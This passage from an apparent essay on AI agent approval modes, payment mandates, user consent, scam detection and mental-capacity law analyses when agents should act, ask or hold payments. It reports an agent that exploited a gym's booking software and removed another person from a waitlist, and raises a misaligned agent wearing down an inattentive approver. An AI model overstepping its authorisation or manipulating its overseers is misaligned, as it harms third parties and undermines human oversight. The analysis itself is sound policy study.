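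According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a later version of the same guide, auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. In October 2026 Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on three paid plans, so the change will also affect people who never write software.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for what it can access and when it must ask for approval. By default, it runs in a sandbox without network access and can change files only in the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI lists three common approval policies. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks when it needs to leave the sandbox, and under "never" it doesn't ask at all. If a user picks "never" but keeps the sandbox, the agent stays confined to it.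 "Full access" removes both the sandbox limits and the prompts.

She can also let a second agent decide when Codex may leave the sandbox, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. This reviewer considers her intent and the action's likely impact. OpenAI keeps it separate because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which puts pressure on it to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The user then consents only by choosing the setting, since nobody asks her about the individual action.

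### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by the part their user plays, and treats that part as something a developer can choose however capable the agent is. Applied to the $40,000 cryptocurrency purchase, its five roles look like this:

| The user's role | Her part in the purchase |
|---|---|
| Operator | She plans the trades and asks the agent to look up fees. |
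| Collaborator | She and the agent divide the work, and she can edit its plan or take over. |
| Consultant | The agent plans the trades and asks how quickly she wants to buy. |
| Approver | The agent works alone, but waits for her when it is stuck or reaches a step she listed in advance. |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read the log or shut it off. |

In auto mode and "on-request" mode, the user is roughly an approver. In bypass mode, she is close to an observer, although she can still interrupt and give new instructions.

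An approver has to say which steps matter before she knows what the steps will be. She can tell the agent to ask about anything consequential, but it may not reliably recognise what is consequential. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also raises the possibility that a misaligned agent could take advantage of an inattentive approver and gradually persuade her to accept riskier actions.

### Mandates with a cap and an expiry date

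A seller can't see which mode a user has chosen. A signed payment mandate solves this by putting her permission into a form that the seller can check:

1. The user states what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and when the permission ends.
2. A digital signature ties the permission to her and reveals any later change to the terms.
3. The agent presents the mandate with its order.
4. The seller or payment company verifies the signature and rejects an order outside the terms.

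If the mandate lets the agent spend up to $40,000 on one exchange until Friday, an order for $45,000 fails, and so does any order on Saturday. The exchange doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what the user wanted. However, an order for $40,000 of a coin that nobody can resell would pass, because the terms don't cover resale.

*When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains how European law could support such mandates. The EU's updated digital identity rules, eIDAS 2, provide for a digital wallet that can carry proof of an agent's authority, such as a statement that it may spend up to €100 on someone's behalf. If money moves, payments law also requires strong customer authentication. A purchase beyond the agent's authority generally doesn't bind the user unless the agent appeared to have authority to make it.

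A valid signature doesn't prove that the user consented. Rida notes that mistake, fraud and duress can still invalidate consent, and that a deceptive interface may count as evidence of fraud. If the agent's app hid the spending cap behind a "Get started" button, the signature would show only that the user had pressed the button.

### Whether choosing a mode is consent

European data-protection law requires consent to be informed, specific, freely given and open to withdrawal. These requirements are also sensible tests for an approval mode.

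Users often have only part of the information. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Participants mostly understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs, but were less sure how the agent used data or what it did in the background. Claude Code shows a one-time notice when it first starts a user in auto mode by default. Before her first session in bypass mode, it displays a warning and prompts her to accept responsibility for whatever happens without permission checks. She can accept that responsibility without knowing which losses are likely.

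To consent to an approval mode, a user needs to know what the agent could do without asking and roughly how often the checks fail. She doesn't need to know everything, just as a patient doesn't need to know every step of an operation.

Specificity is a bigger problem, because authorising a goal doesn't authorise every way of reaching it. The Indian Express reported that an Australian asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software, booked classes weeks before bookings opened and removed someone ahead of him from the list. The harm to that person means the case isn't purely self-regarding.

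Claude Code applies a strict test to permissions that a user gives in conversation. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval covers only one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones. By that standard, choosing bypass mode does not approve any specific action.

More detailed rules may not fix this. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. But the participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up, so asking at the time didn't reliably prevent overreach either.

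Whether the choice is free depends on the alternatives. Salerno and colleagues also cite a comparison of five commercial agents, which often left users to choose between burdensome approvals and automated decisions they could barely inspect or control. Someone who turns on auto mode to escape two hundred prompts a day has chosen it, but she might have preferred ten useful prompts to either auto mode or the two hundred. Claude Code adds "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to some prompts, which makes switching easiest when the user is most tired of prompts. A user who never changes the setting hasn't chosen auto mode.

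In principle, a user can easily revoke consent. In a Claude Code terminal, she can press Shift+Tab to change the mode, although telling Claude in chat to change it doesn't work. But she can withdraw permission only for actions the agent hasn't yet taken, and she has to be present to withdraw it.

Like a habitual click, then, choosing a mode is better consent to routine steps than to a serious one that is quite unlike them.

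### A discount with a catch

Suppose the user has turned off trade approvals. Before going to bed, she tells her agent to buy $40,000 of the coin overnight at the best price it can find. At 2 a.m. the agent finds a seller offering 2% off if the buyer agrees not to resell for a year. Neither she nor the agent foresaw this, and the purchase would be final.

Her order literally covers the discount, since it is the best price. But she probably expected to be able to sell the coin the next morning if she changed her mind. The agent should buy at the ordinary price and tell her about the offer when she wakes. This costs her $800, which is small compared with being unable to sell for a year. If every seller imposed the same condition, the agent should message her and wait.

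The agent would be checking what she authorised, not whether the purchase was wise. If she had written that a year's lock-up was fine, it would have no reason to hesitate. Turning off prompts let the agent make the purchase she had described without asking her, but it didn't authorise a purchase on different terms, though she may complain that she turned them off so that she could sleep. If she had told the agent to use its own judgement about anything unexpected, it would have a stronger case for accepting the discount, particularly if she had also said that she planned to hold the coin for years.

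If an agent tries to delete a critical folder in Claude Code's auto or bypass mode, the terminal normally shows a prompt for two minutes. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the command and lets the agent continue with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind without waiting, until the user sends a new message.

Treating silence as a refusal makes sense for deletions, because the user can still delete the folder in the morning. It works less well for trades, because the price may have changed by then.

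### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's choices change with experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

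Anthropic thinks experienced users have shifted from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, choosing a mode can be a form of ongoing consent, since these users are watching and prepared to withdraw it.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which may have nothing to do with risk. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who grant more autonomy review the remaining requests more carefully.

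In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that almost half of active terminal users had written rules approving some commands in advance. The data come from before auto mode became the default, so users who turned off approvals had to do so themselves. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any action. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent delete files, even though the rule sounds limited.

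In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take four it couldn't undo. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where unexpected steps are presumably more common. Claude classified the actions, and it couldn't see safeguards that customers applied elsewhere.

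### When software predicts the answer

A system could also learn what a user usually approves and answer permission requests for her. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which of their data it could share in various situations. The researchers' model predicted individual decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any record of the person's earlier decisions, and a record of one to four requests raised that by 10.8%. On high-confidence predictions alone, its accuracy was 94.4%.

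The participants were deciding about data in hypothetical situations, so the results don't show that a model could predict whether someone would sell her savings. Even if it could, a predicted yes would not be the same as her actually saying yes. A waiter may know that a regular customer always orders the fish, but he can't charge her for it before she orders.

A defender could reply that a user can ask an agent to act on its predictions, much as a customer can ask a waiter for "the usual", and that her consent comes from that request. This reply is convincing for small, familiar decisions, but less so when the prediction relies on strangers' choices. Wu and colleagues combined each person's own history with the choices of similar people, so a prediction that a user would approve could rest mostly on other people's approvals.

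Past approvals can also mislead. In a test of *Hedwig* (2026), which adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, a simulated user approved 19 of 20 requests. The system inferred that this user wanted fewer check-ins and let low-risk plans proceed without approval, though signs of serious risk still stopped the agent. But, as with Claude Code's prompts, a high approval rate could reflect trust, harmless requests or approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as evidence of stable preferences.

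It seems safer for an agent to use predictions about the user to decide when to ask her than to answer for her. If the model predicts that she would refuse, the agent can pause and check. If the model predicts that she would agree, the agent can go ahead with an action that is easy to undo, but it should still ask before selling the index funds on its own initiative.

### Asking to be stopped

One afternoon, a user tells her agent not to let her trade cryptocurrency between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., because she makes her worst decisions at night. Later that week, a coin she owns falls by a third, and at 1 a.m. she orders the agent to sell all of it.

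One argument for refusing is that the rule is useless unless it blocks orders like this one. The user foresaw that she would want to trade one night and consented to the refusal, so refusing isn't paternalistic under Dworkin's definition. She may also have relied on the agent instead of setting up a stronger barrier. Gamblers in Britain can already bind themselves this way by joining Gamstop, a national self-exclusion scheme. Someone who joins for six months can't cancel early.

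But the money is still hers on Wednesday, and people can normally withdraw their consent. She may also have learned something since Sunday, for example that hackers have broken into the exchange. If the agent held her to the rule, she could lose the rest of her money. A human agent would normally follow his principal's latest instruction.

The earlier self isn't always wiser, either. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who arranges to give his future estates to the peasants and makes his wife promise not to let his older self cancel the gift. The older man may be thinking just as clearly but have different ideals. The night-trading rule has a better claim to bind the later self than the nobleman's arrangement does, because it targets a temporary state of mind that the user herself distrusts.

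The agent's response should depend largely on whether she asked for a warning ("Remind me not to trade at night") or a refusal ("Don't let me, even if I insist"). On Sunday, the agent should ask whether her rule still holds if she tells it to make an exception, whether it covers selling to limit a loss, and when it ends. If she answered clearly, the agent should follow her answers. Otherwise, it should remind her of the rule once and then sell, because an ambiguous request is a poor reason to withhold her own money.

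Claude Code lets a user's later decision override her earlier one. If she tells it not to publish her code until she has reviewed it, auto mode blocks publication until she lifts the restriction in a later message. Claude can't lift it by judging that she has reviewed enough. The restriction can also be lost if the software condenses the conversation, as Yue's instruction was, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

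A deny rule protects the user from the agent, but she could delete it at 1 a.m. Protecting her from herself requires someone else to enforce the limit, such as a broker with a mandate that is valid only during the day and takes a day to change. Even then, she might be able to sell through the broker's app. If she can, the agent's refusal is easier to justify, because it doesn't trap her, but less likely to work.

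### Prompts that stay on

A user may still see a prompt after turning off every one she can. Critics can object that this is paternalistic because the software imposes a protection she has declined. If she understands the risk, the prompt is a very mild form of hard paternalism.

Developers can reply that these prompts mainly catch the agent's mistakes. If an agent tries to empty a folder but accidentally leaves the folder's name blank, the computer may start deleting from the top of the disk. A prompt before the command runs lets the user stop a deletion she almost certainly didn't want. She can also run the command herself, so the prompt doesn't take away the option.

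Another reply is that the person who turned off the approval prompts may not be the user. Claude Code ignores bypass mode if a project's own settings file turns it on, so someone who shares a project can't use that file to turn off other people's prompts.

The first reply is a reason to have the prompt on by default, but not to stop an informed user from turning it off. By November 2026, Anthropic had largely accepted this point for deletions. Users in bypass mode can now remove the prompt for critical folders with a setting whose name includes "even more dangerously skip permissions". They have to set it before starting the program, and Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment whose contents they could do without.

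This seems a good compromise. The user only has to change the setting once, which takes a minute, and going looking for it is much better evidence of consent than pressing Shift+Tab. Most of the remaining compulsory prompts aren't paternalistic, because they come from ask rules the user wrote herself or from her employer, which can decide how people use its systems.

A compulsory prompt before every large trade would be harder to defend, because a broker's software can catch many of the agent's mistakes by comparing each trade with the user's order, without asking her anything. If she understands that turning off the prompts could let her agent spend the whole balance of its account without asking her, and still wants them off, the broker should allow it, as Robinhood does.

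## When the user appears to be the victim of a scam

A user who wants no prompts before a $40,000 cryptocurrency purchase may know what she is doing, or she may be acting on what a fraudster has told her. In an authorised payment scam, the victim gives the order herself, so confirming that the order came from her won't stop it. Victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*.

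### How a victim comes to give the order

The investment scams that the Singapore police describe tend to follow a pattern. Someone answers an online advertisement for free investment tips, and the scammers invite her to a WhatsApp group that looks like a learning community. "Mentors" in the group recommend investments, and other members, who are also scammers, praise the results. She sends money to a bank account or a crypto wallet, sometimes through a fake app that shows her balance growing. Some victims get small sums back at first. Victims typically discover the fraud when they can't withdraw a large amount, or when the scammers keep demanding "fees" and "taxes" before releasing it.

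The user could have heard about her coin in such a group. Her order to the agent would read the same as before.

According to *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, these scripts work because they exploit people's willingness to trust, their response to scarcity, their habit of judging an offer by what it resembles, and the fast, emotional thinking that urgency produces. After a first payment, victims look for signs that they chose well, and a fake profit provides one. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening, according to UK Finance, which represents British banks.

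The kind of scam an agent encounters will depend on its job. A shopping agent will see many small frauds, while a brokerage agent will see fewer but much larger ones. In Britain in 2024, purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, made up 71% of cases and cost victims about £660 each. Investment scams made up 4% of cases but 32% of the money lost, at about £18,600 each.

### A payment that rests on a lie

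*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) distinguishes two types of scam. In a malicious redirection, the victim means to pay her builder, for example, but a thief has put his own account number on the invoice. In a malicious payee scam, the victim pays the person she meant to pay, but that person has lied about what the money is for.

An agent that stops a payment redirected to a scammer is doing what the user wants, because she asked it to pay the builder. Its decision doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about her welfare.

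The malicious payee is a harder case because the order names the person the user wants to pay. British law treats such an order as the customer's own, as in Philipp v Barclays. But it may still fail Feinberg's test of voluntariness because the victim, like the man who doesn't know his apple is poisoned, is mistaken about what she is choosing. The case for intervening is also stronger than it is for an ordinary mistake, because the scammer deceived her to get her money, and an agent that follows her order is in effect deferring to the scammer.

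This argument doesn't cover every bad investment. A promoter who is wildly optimistic about a volatile coin may be foolish without being dishonest, and if so, an agent that calls his coin a scam is only expressing its own disapproval. The argument also doesn't cover a user who knows she may be the victim of a lie. Suppose she says the man she met online is probably lying, but she will send him $2,000 anyway because he might not be. It is a sad bet, but she has the facts, and stopping her would be hard paternalism.

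A victim may see the evidence of fraud and reject it. If the fraudster is still messaging her with an answer to every doubt, her disbelief is partly his doing, which weakens the argument that she has weighed the facts and reached her own conclusion. That argument is persuasive if she has thought about the evidence alone.

### From a first signal to a refusal

The agent first has to notice the signs of a scam. A bank may see little more than the payee, the amount and the account's history, but an agent with access to the user's mailbox may also see the invitation to the group, the promised return and a Friday deadline. A fraudster can hide much of this by keeping the conversation on the phone. Many honest payments also look alarming, such as a deposit on a house, which involves a large sum, a new payee and a deadline. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based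 approach to payments* (2024) warns British payment firms that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, because even people with predictable habits make one from time to time. An unusual payment does give a firm a reason to inquire further.

The agent can do that by asking an open question. "How did you hear about this coin?" is better than "Is anyone pressuring you to buy it?", which a victim can answer with a sincere no. But fraudsters coach their victims, who may have a story ready, as Dr Philipp did for the cashier. A buyer who isn't being scammed may refuse to answer because the purchase is none of the agent's business, so the agent shouldn't treat a refusal as evidence of fraud.

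If the answer is worrying, the agent can state the pattern:

> Investment scams often start in a chat group like the one you describe, with an app that shows early profits. Problems usually start when people try to withdraw a large amount. Have you withdrawn any money yet?

This gives the user something she can check herself without accusing anyone, which matters if the group turns out to be a real investment club. The check is imperfect because scammers sometimes let victims withdraw small amounts early on, and a scammer can also tell her in advance to expect this warning.

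Verifying the payee independently depends less on what the user believes. If an emailed invoice has a new account number, the agent can compare it with older invoices and suggest that the user ring the supplier on the number they have always used, not the one in the email. Scams that impersonate suppliers or managers by email cost victims in Singapore S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. British banks offer Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the account. It can expose an impostor who gives his own account details, but not one whose account is in the name the victim expects. A crypto wallet's address usually has no name to check. An honest new business may have too little history for the agent to confirm anything about it.

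The agent can propose a delay, for example until the user has spoken to someone who isn't involved in the deal. If she agrees, the delay isn't paternalistic. Delay usually hurts a fraudster more than an honest seller, because urgency is one of the fraudster's main tools. But a fraudster can tell her that the offer closes tonight, or use the extra time to reassure her. Delay can also harm a user whose deal is genuine, since she may lose a house she wanted to buy.

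Declining the payment is the agent's last step, and it may not stop the scam. Firms that the Financial Conduct Authority consulted pointed out that a victim who trusts the fraudster may simply pay through another provider. If the agent declines without persuading her, she may pay through her banking app and stop telling the agent anything. Someone making a legitimate purchase, meanwhile, may depend on the agent and have no other way to pay. So the agent needs evidence about the particular payee before it declines, such as a police notice about the account, and it should tell the user what that evidence is.

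### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector will flag more honest payments than scams, because scams are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 payments are scams, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 90 scams and 1,998 honest payments.

| | Scams | Genuine payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
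| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, are correct. If the agent blocked every flagged payment, it would stop about 22 legitimate payments for each victim it protected.

In the decision model, the threshold for blocking was V / (V + L). A scam victim can lose the whole $40,000, so L is larger than it was for an unwise investment. If the order is worth $2,000 to a user who is not being deceived, the threshold falls from 0.17 to about 0.048. An alarm that is right 4.3% of the time is still below that threshold, so it doesn't justify blocking the order. It does easily justify asking the user a question. If the question leads 30% of victims to withdraw, it saves an average of about $517 per flagged order and costs perhaps $2 of the user's time.

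A question can also act as a second detector. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of the 90 flagged victims give an answer that fits a known scam, and so do 40 of the 1,998 honest payers. Among the 100 people who give such answers, the chance of a scam is 60%, which is high enough to justify a hold. If fraudsters coach their victims so well that only 15 give such answers, the chance drops to 27%. That would still justify a hold for the people whose answers fit, so coaching does harm mainly because 75 of the 90 victims would get past the question.

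However, someone who makes fifty payments a month would see about one of these questions a month, and only about one every two years would involve a real scam. By then she may be dismissing the questions without reading them, as Claude Code's users did with their prompts.

Real scams may be rarer still. British scam losses came to £116 for every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the country's instant bank transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026). The share of payments that are scams may differ from this share of money. But if the two were equal, 11.6 in every 100,000 payments would be scams, and the same detector would be right about once in 190 alarms.

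Flagging fewer honest payments is the most valuable improvement. In the original example, catching all 100 scams instead of 90 would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 31%.

### Language models as detectors

Powdthavee's experiment showed that language models can recognise a textbook fraud. But a test with twelve investments can't show whether a model would wrongly flag 2% of ordinary payments or 0.2%, and that error rate matters most in practice. To find out, a developer would have to test the model on thousands of genuine payments, including hard cases such as house deposits and gifts to relatives abroad.

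Models also have to stay suspicious when a coached victim pushes back, which GPT-4o mini did poorly in that experiment. They then have to act on the suspicion, which agents in *ScamWorld* sometimes failed to do.

The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish support warning a scam victim and checking her order. Their clauses on respecting the user's final decision make sense when she understands what she is buying, but an agent that applied them mechanically would warn a deceived user once and then send the money.

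### Buttons that work better than warnings

Akesson and colleagues tested whether changes to a banking app could stop people from falling for these scams. Nearly 9,000 British adults completed three payment tasks in a mock app: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from an online seller, and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants had an incentive to make the genuine payments and avoid the fraudulent one. The control group saw warnings like those banks already used.

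Adding messages about how much money people could lose, or about what others do, reduced the share of people who fell for the fraud by 18%. The effect faded with repetition and was no longer significant when the fraud came third. A different design showed warnings mainly on risky payments and added prominent buttons to cancel or postpone them. People who saw it were 81% less likely to fall for the fraud than the control group. The effect of the buttons grew with repetition, reaching a 94% reduction when the fraud came third.

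The researchers suggest that a clear exit helps people who already distrust the request but don't know how to stop. An agent could offer one by ending its message with the options "Pay now", "Hold until tomorrow" and "Cancel", instead of adding another paragraph about fraud. These options preserve the user's choice better than a block does, and probably better than a frightening warning.

However, the 81% probably overstates how much the buttons would help real victims. Participants faced one fraud in three payments, knew they were in a study, and had no fraudster on the phone telling them which button to press. The figure also leaves out any genuine payments that the buttons led people to cancel. A trial in a live app would resolve these doubts, but Akesson and colleagues estimate it might need many millions of payments because fraud is rare.

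### Four days and a refund in Britain

Since 30 October 2024, British payment firms have had more time to investigate a suspicious transfer. A minister said that the change would give banks time to "break the fraudster's spell", as EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* recounts. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, the rules work like this:

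1. By the end of the business day after it receives the order, the firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has been dishonest. Speculation isn't enough, and the grounds need an objective factual basis.
2. It may then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, but only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, such as the police.
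3. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it, and anything it needs from her, unless the law forbids this or it comes to suspect her too.
4. It must pay as soon as it establishes that it should. It may not wait out the four days as a matter of policy.

The firm must cover interest and charges from the delay, such as a late-payment fee, but not profit the customer missed because she couldn't invest in time. So a mistaken hold could leave someone who wanted a volatile coin with an uncompensated loss. The authority also expects firms to treat payments made through a licensed third-party app like any others, unless they have objective evidence for doing otherwise. By the same reasoning, a firm shouldn't suspect a payment merely because an AI agent sent it.

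Since 7 October 2024, Britain has also required payment firms to reimburse victims in all but exceptional cases, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026). Reimbursement is capped at £85,000, though some firms choose to pay more, and a firm may deduct up to £100. By the end of March 2026, firms had returned £316 million, or 88% of the money in claims that qualified (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Many losses don't qualify, but Frontier Economics found that the share of all confirmed losses from these scams that was reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%.

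Frontier Economics also compared the months after the change with April to December 2023. The value of comparable scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The biggest reductions came at the firms that had the most fraud beforehand, which suggests that the reimbursement rule was a major cause. But the number of scams rose again in spring and summer 2025. Losses from international transfers also grew by £39 million a year, so some fraud may have moved outside the scheme's reach. UK Finance adds that the evaluation will undercount investment and romance scams because victims often report them late. The evaluation didn't cover the four-day delay, so the fall in losses is not evidence that delays work.

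One worry was that people would take less care if they expected a refund. The regulator has seen no sign of this, and firms have rejected only 3% of claims because the customer was careless. That is weak reassurance, because firms apply the carelessness test so differently. One rejected more than a quarter of its cases on this ground, while others never used it. The regulator plans to consult on the scheme in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

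Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had made some payments more inconvenient, but it saw little evidence of wider harm. Firms aimed much of the extra friction at riskier transfers, including those involving cryptocurrency, so honest cryptocurrency buyers probably faced more of it than most people.

### Twelve orders in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 goes further by letting police order banks to restrict a victim's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit if the police have compelling evidence that she is about to send money to a scammer, even willingly. TRT World's *Singapore anti-scam law lets police freeze bank accounts* describes an order as a last resort, for use when every other effort to convince her has failed. An order lasts 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times, for a total of about six months. She can still withdraw money for living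 expenses.

The police consider whether a suspected victim has already sent money and is still in contact with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025). Both factors are sensible to consider because they help distinguish someone who is being deceived from someone who is merely making a strange decision.

The police had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer. Two ran for the maximum period, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. The government decided not to prioritise milder restrictions, such as transaction limits, because banks said these would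 require significant changes to their systems.

Twelve orders is very few for a country that recorded 16,821 scam cases in the first half of 2026, which suggests that the police have so far treated the orders as a last resort. So few orders can't explain much of the 17.9% fall in scam losses from a year earlier. They also provide little evidence that time alone will persuade people. The minister who presented the law said it was meant to "buy the police more time" to convince victims, but only one order had ended early, and two people had spent about six months under restriction.

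### A licence to monitor and veto

Critics can object that scam protection could justify almost any intrusion. An agent has to read the user's messages to notice signs of a scam, and ask about her friends, her lover or her politics to interpret them. If it also treats her denials as proof that someone has coached her, nothing she says can convince it that she isn't being scammed. An agent built to stop fraud could end up vetting every unusual gift and donation.

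The Singaporean law attracted similar criticism. Jamus Lim, an opposition MP, supported it but called it a significant intrusion into private transactions, and a political analyst suggested that it was another sign of the country's "nanny state". In September 2026, twenty months after passing it, parliament gave the police further powers. According to The Straits Times' *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*, the police can now order companies to disclose information about accounts, disable an account for up to 30 days with one extension, or restrict a person's access to services for up to three years, and they may use AI to issue orders. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that MPs worried during the debate about innocent people losing access to their bank accounts. The additions show how quickly a government can expand such powers,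 but they aren't evidence that protecting victims led to controlling victims, because they are mainly for use against scammers and the people who supply scammers with accounts.

Defenders reply that a short delay preserves the user's choice. If the agent holds the payment until tomorrow, the user can still make it then, but she can't recall cryptocurrency that has already gone to a scammer. This reply is good when the payment can wait, but weaker when the price is moving or a seller has another buyer. It fails if the agent keeps renewing the delay, because the agent is then refusing the payment.

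The British rules suggest how to keep a hold from becoming a veto. An agent should hold a payment only if it has facts that point to someone else's dishonesty. It should tell the user those facts, set an end time, and release the payment as soon as she or the payee resolves the doubt. It should not extend the hold merely because she is still determined to pay. If she tells the agent something it didn't know, such as that she has visited the builder's office, that should count in her favour even though a coached victim might say the same thing. The agent can usually check whether it is true.

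Monitoring needs its own limits, which a delay doesn't provide. The agent could search only the messages connected with a payment it has already flagged, and tell the user it has done so. It shouldn't contact her bank or her family without her permission. She should also be able to turn the search off, though a fraudster might tell her to do so. A waiting period she agreed to in advance would help here, as it would when she changes her agent's role.

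If the hold ends and the agent's only evidence of a scam is a resemblance to known scams, it should make the payment, because many people making legitimate payments have told stories similar to those of many victims.

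## When the user's capacity to decide is in doubt

A scam victim can usually reason well but has false information. An agent may also meet a user who has the right information but can't use it, perhaps because she has dementia, is in a manic episode or is drunk. Soft paternalism would let the agent check whether she can make the decision, and hold the order if she can't. But suggesting that someone can't think is much more personal than telling her she may have the wrong information.

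### One decision at one time

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, requires everyone to assume that a person has the capacity to decide until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her. Nor may they do so "merely because" her decision is unwise. Anyone who does decide for her must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive course would do.

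Capacity here means the ability to make a specific decision at a particular time, as Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains. Someone with early dementia may be able to choose a television but not a mortgage, and may cope with the mortgage better in the morning than at night. A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do one of the following:

1. understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way;
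2. retain it for long enough to decide;
3. use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
4. communicate the decision by some means.

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The impairment or disturbance can be temporary, and Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* includes the effects of drugs and alcohol. But under section 2 of the Act itself, nobody can establish a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, appearance or condition, or from behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. A court decides the question on the balance of probabilities.

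Suppose the user who ordered $40,000 of cryptocurrency says, "I know it has few buyers and I could lose most of this, but I'd rather have the chance." She has understood the facts, kept them in mind, weighed them against something she wants, and stated her decision, though her plan may still be a bad one.

Weighing is the hardest of the four to judge. A manic user might recite the risks perfectly while feeling certain that they don't apply to her. But an observer who dislikes her conclusion can too easily decide that she failed to weigh the facts, and the rule about unwise decisions exists to prevent this. Still, under the Act's code of practice, a decision that is plainly out of character can be a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove incapacity.

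### Support instead of a verdict

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and requires governments to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that functional tests like the one in the English Act discriminate against disabled people, and that governments should replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making.

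In supported decision-making, the person chooses someone who explains the options, gives her time, and helps her tell others what she wants, but doesn't decide for her. If serious efforts fail to establish what she wants, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. The English Act instead requires them to act in her best interests, though they must take her wishes into account.

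The committee's approach is harder to apply when a person's will and preferences conflict. During a manic episode, a user may insist on spending savings she has guarded for twenty years. Her present will is to spend the money, but her settled preference is to keep it, and a supporter can't follow both. A defender of Article 12 can answer that the supporter should remind her of what she has always wanted and, while she is well, help her plan for such episodes. That answer won't satisfy someone who thinks her savings need immediate protection.

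For most of what an agent does, though, both approaches recommend first helping the user decide, because the Act also requires such help before any finding of incapacity. An agent is well suited to this: it can reduce a 40-page lease to the five terms that matter, read them aloud, answer the same question ten times, and raise the matter again when the user is most alert. The danger, as with any adviser who has access to the user's money, is that the agent can influence the decision by choosing which five terms to present.

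### How an American broker places a hold

A protective hold is a temporary stop on a transaction while someone checks for possible exploitation or incapacity. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers, gave them a common procedure for such holds in 2018 with Rule 2165. At first the rule covered only money or securities leaving an account. Since March 2022 it has also covered trades in securities, so a broker can put a hold on the sale of a customer's index funds.

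As FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* sets out, the customer must be at least 65, or an adult whom the firm reasonably believes to have an impairment that leaves her unable to protect her own interests. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The firm must reasonably believe that someone has exploited the customer financially, is doing so, or has tried or will try to.
2. A supervisor, compliance officer or lawyer whose job title appears in the firm's written procedures authorises the hold.
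3. The firm immediately starts an internal review of the facts.
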